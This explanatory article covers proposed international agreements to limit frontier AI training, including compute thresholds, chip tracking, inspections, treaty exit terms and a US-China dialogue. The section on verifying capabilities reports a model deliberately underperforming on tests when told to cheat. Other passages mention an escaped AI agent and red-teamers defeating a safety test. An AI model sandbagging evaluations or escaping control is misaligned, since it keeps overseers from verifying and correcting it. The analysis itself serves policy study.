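These limits would soon fail if AI methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would then take

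10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

after n years, which drops below 10²² in a little over four years. Developers could then train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also bans or controls research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

The draft would give states 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them at declared sites, where inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor them for banned training. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

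The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A government that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. It can also request a "challenge inspection" of a particular site. If the council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council can respond to a violation by ordering closer monitoring, making the state give up chips, or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on the chips, even in countries that never signed.

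The draft focuses on training because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running. They warn that a model able to automate a large part of AI research would also need controls on its use, which would be more invasive. If Jensen Huang was right that AGI has arrived, the draft as written is probably too late.

### How the limits would end

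The MIRI draft has no end date. MIRI suggests that states might lift the limits once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of solving problems, but it leaves the exact conditions open. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, addresses this gap. It examines eight earlier cases, including treaties on warships, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and finds that none set conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover how an unhappy member can leave.

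Finke compares several conditions for relaxing limits on AI:

- **A fixed date** is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but it may arrive before AI is any safer. Developers who expect the limits to end could also spend the time preparing to race.
- **A period without AI incidents** is easy to check. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a quiet period under the limits is weak evidence about what would happen without them.
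- **Progress in safety** measures what matters most, but states would have to agree on how to judge it.

A safety test that Finke describes shows how hard that judgement could be. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful content, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If states had relied on the first result under the treaty, they would have relaxed the limits too early.

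Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A state that wanted the limits gone could reject every condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to end. Finke suggests that only some of the parties might need to agree, which would help if the drafters chose those parties well.

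The two proposals also set different terms for withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave with four months' notice after "extraordinary events", because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty got enough chips to catch up, a member could then leave in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must first hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The agreement's procedures would no longer apply to that state after it left, but other states could still attack its AI projects to enforce the limits. Those terms might keep members from leaving, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

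### What one state can check about another

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and many staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites immediately. Future chips might also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world.

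The main gap is in chips that have already left the legal market. The MIRI draft's authors estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. How easily foreign inspectors could find such chips depends on how many are in one place. The ratings below are the authors' own judgements, not test results:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Satellites | Power monitoring | Sales records | Whistleblowers |
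|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some use | Little use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Little use | Little use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Little use | Little use | Very useful | Very useful |

An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, along with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 needs about 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out at an ordinary factory. For smaller sites, inspectors would depend on paperwork and whistleblowers, so the draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

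Inspectors at a known data centre must also find out whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. They could ask the operator to account for every hour of chip time, then check the account by rerunning some of the declared work. Suppose the operator of a site with 1,000 H100s can account for 700,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The other 20,000 chip-hours could supply about 7 × 10²² calculations, which is far too few for a banned run but enough for one that needed approval. Another method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

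**A model's abilities are much harder to verify** because they leave no comparable physical trace. Scher and Thiergart identify three problems: confirming that inspectors have the right model, protecting each side's secrets from the other, and designing tests that work. A sealed area inside a chip, which runs only code that both sides have approved, could help with the first two but would not improve the tests. A government could present last year's model instead of its newest one, and a capable model might do badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI told it to cheat.

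The amount of computation is therefore much easier for states to agree on, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Even the techniques for verifying computation are not ready. Most need years of research, although Scher and Thiergart think that physical access to data centres could often replace them.

### A suspected secret project

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force, and Chinese officials suspect that an American company is secretly training a model in a former aluminium smelter. Sales records show that a dealer bought 10,000 H100s that never reached a declared site. Satellites show heat and a busy substation, but a working smelter would explain both. Then a cooling technician reports rooms full of servers. (The case is invented.)

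On Day 0, China asks the United States for an explanation. It could request an inspection straight away, but it wants to avoid a public quarrel.

**Day 5.** The American government replies, on the last permitted day, that the building is a smelter. China requests a challenge inspection.

**Day 6.** If the council approved the inspection at once, inspectors enter. Officials have meanwhile watched the site and searched vehicles leaving it.

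At the speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days and could perform five times that many in the six days of the dispute. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 117 days. The procedure is therefore too slow to prevent a violation, but it could interrupt a frontier-size run if suspicion arose early enough.

Once inside, the inspectors could count the chips within hours. If electricity records showed that the site had been running for 60 days, they could work out that it had done at most about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. They could prove a violation without testing the model. Finding out whether the model was AGI would take much longer, and the company might already have copied the trained parameters elsewhere.

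The inspection might never happen, because the council can approve one only by consensus and the United States, as a member, could block an inspection of its own territory. China could do the same if the roles were reversed. The accuser would then have to drop the matter or resort to sanctions, sabotage or an attack. Under the draft, other parties should not retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but it is hard to imagine either country accepting a strike on its own soil. It would be safer to deny a suspect any vote on its own inspection.

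### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have taken a much smaller step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

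A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government could use it as intended and never mention an AGI that hadn't caused an incident.

Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their full agreement. The second stage includes secure channels between American and Chinese officials. The two countries would also notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including what each can do and where its data centres are. Adding these notifications and reports to the September channel would bring it much closer to a post-detection protocol.

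### Objections and replies

Washington and Beijing are very unlikely to sign the MIRI draft soon. The draft concedes that the political will is missing, and Trump has already rejected global control of AI. Signing would also mean that the United States gives up its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. The draft responds that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to act, and that states can begin with less demanding measures. The second argument is more convincing, since the September channel is one such measure.

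The agreement could also concentrate power for a very long time. The American and Chinese members of the council could amend it without any other party's consent, and either could block any attempt to relax the limits. Their officials would interview AI researchers and monitor where they work. The paper responds that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a good argument for some agreement, but it doesn't justify giving two governments so much control over everyone else. Other members could have a vote on amendments, and Finke's five-year limit would force the council to make its case again.

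**People would lose some of the benefits of better AI**, such as faster medical research. The draft reduces this loss by letting companies keep running existing models and by encouraging work on specific uses such as drug discovery and self-driving cars. But development of better general-purpose models would mostly stop, and nobody knows how much those models would have been worth. Under the conditional treaty, people would lose fewer of these benefits if the auditors were right, because companies could go ahead with a large model that passed its audits.

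The argument for limiting computation before danger is proven is that proof may come too late. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a government that waits for proof may get it from a system that already exists and that thieves can copy. Those who prefer to wait can answer that a limit on computation also stops many harmless projects, and that states are more likely to accept a halt once they have seen evidence.

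States could meet both concerns by starting the cheaper work now and making a ban depend on a tripwire. They would have to set the tripwire well short of AGI because preparation is slow. The draft's 120-day deadline for finding chips looks optimistic, since a phased timetable in the accompanying appendix allows two years for the smallest groups. Scher and colleagues also expect secure remote monitoring of chips to take another two to five years to develop.
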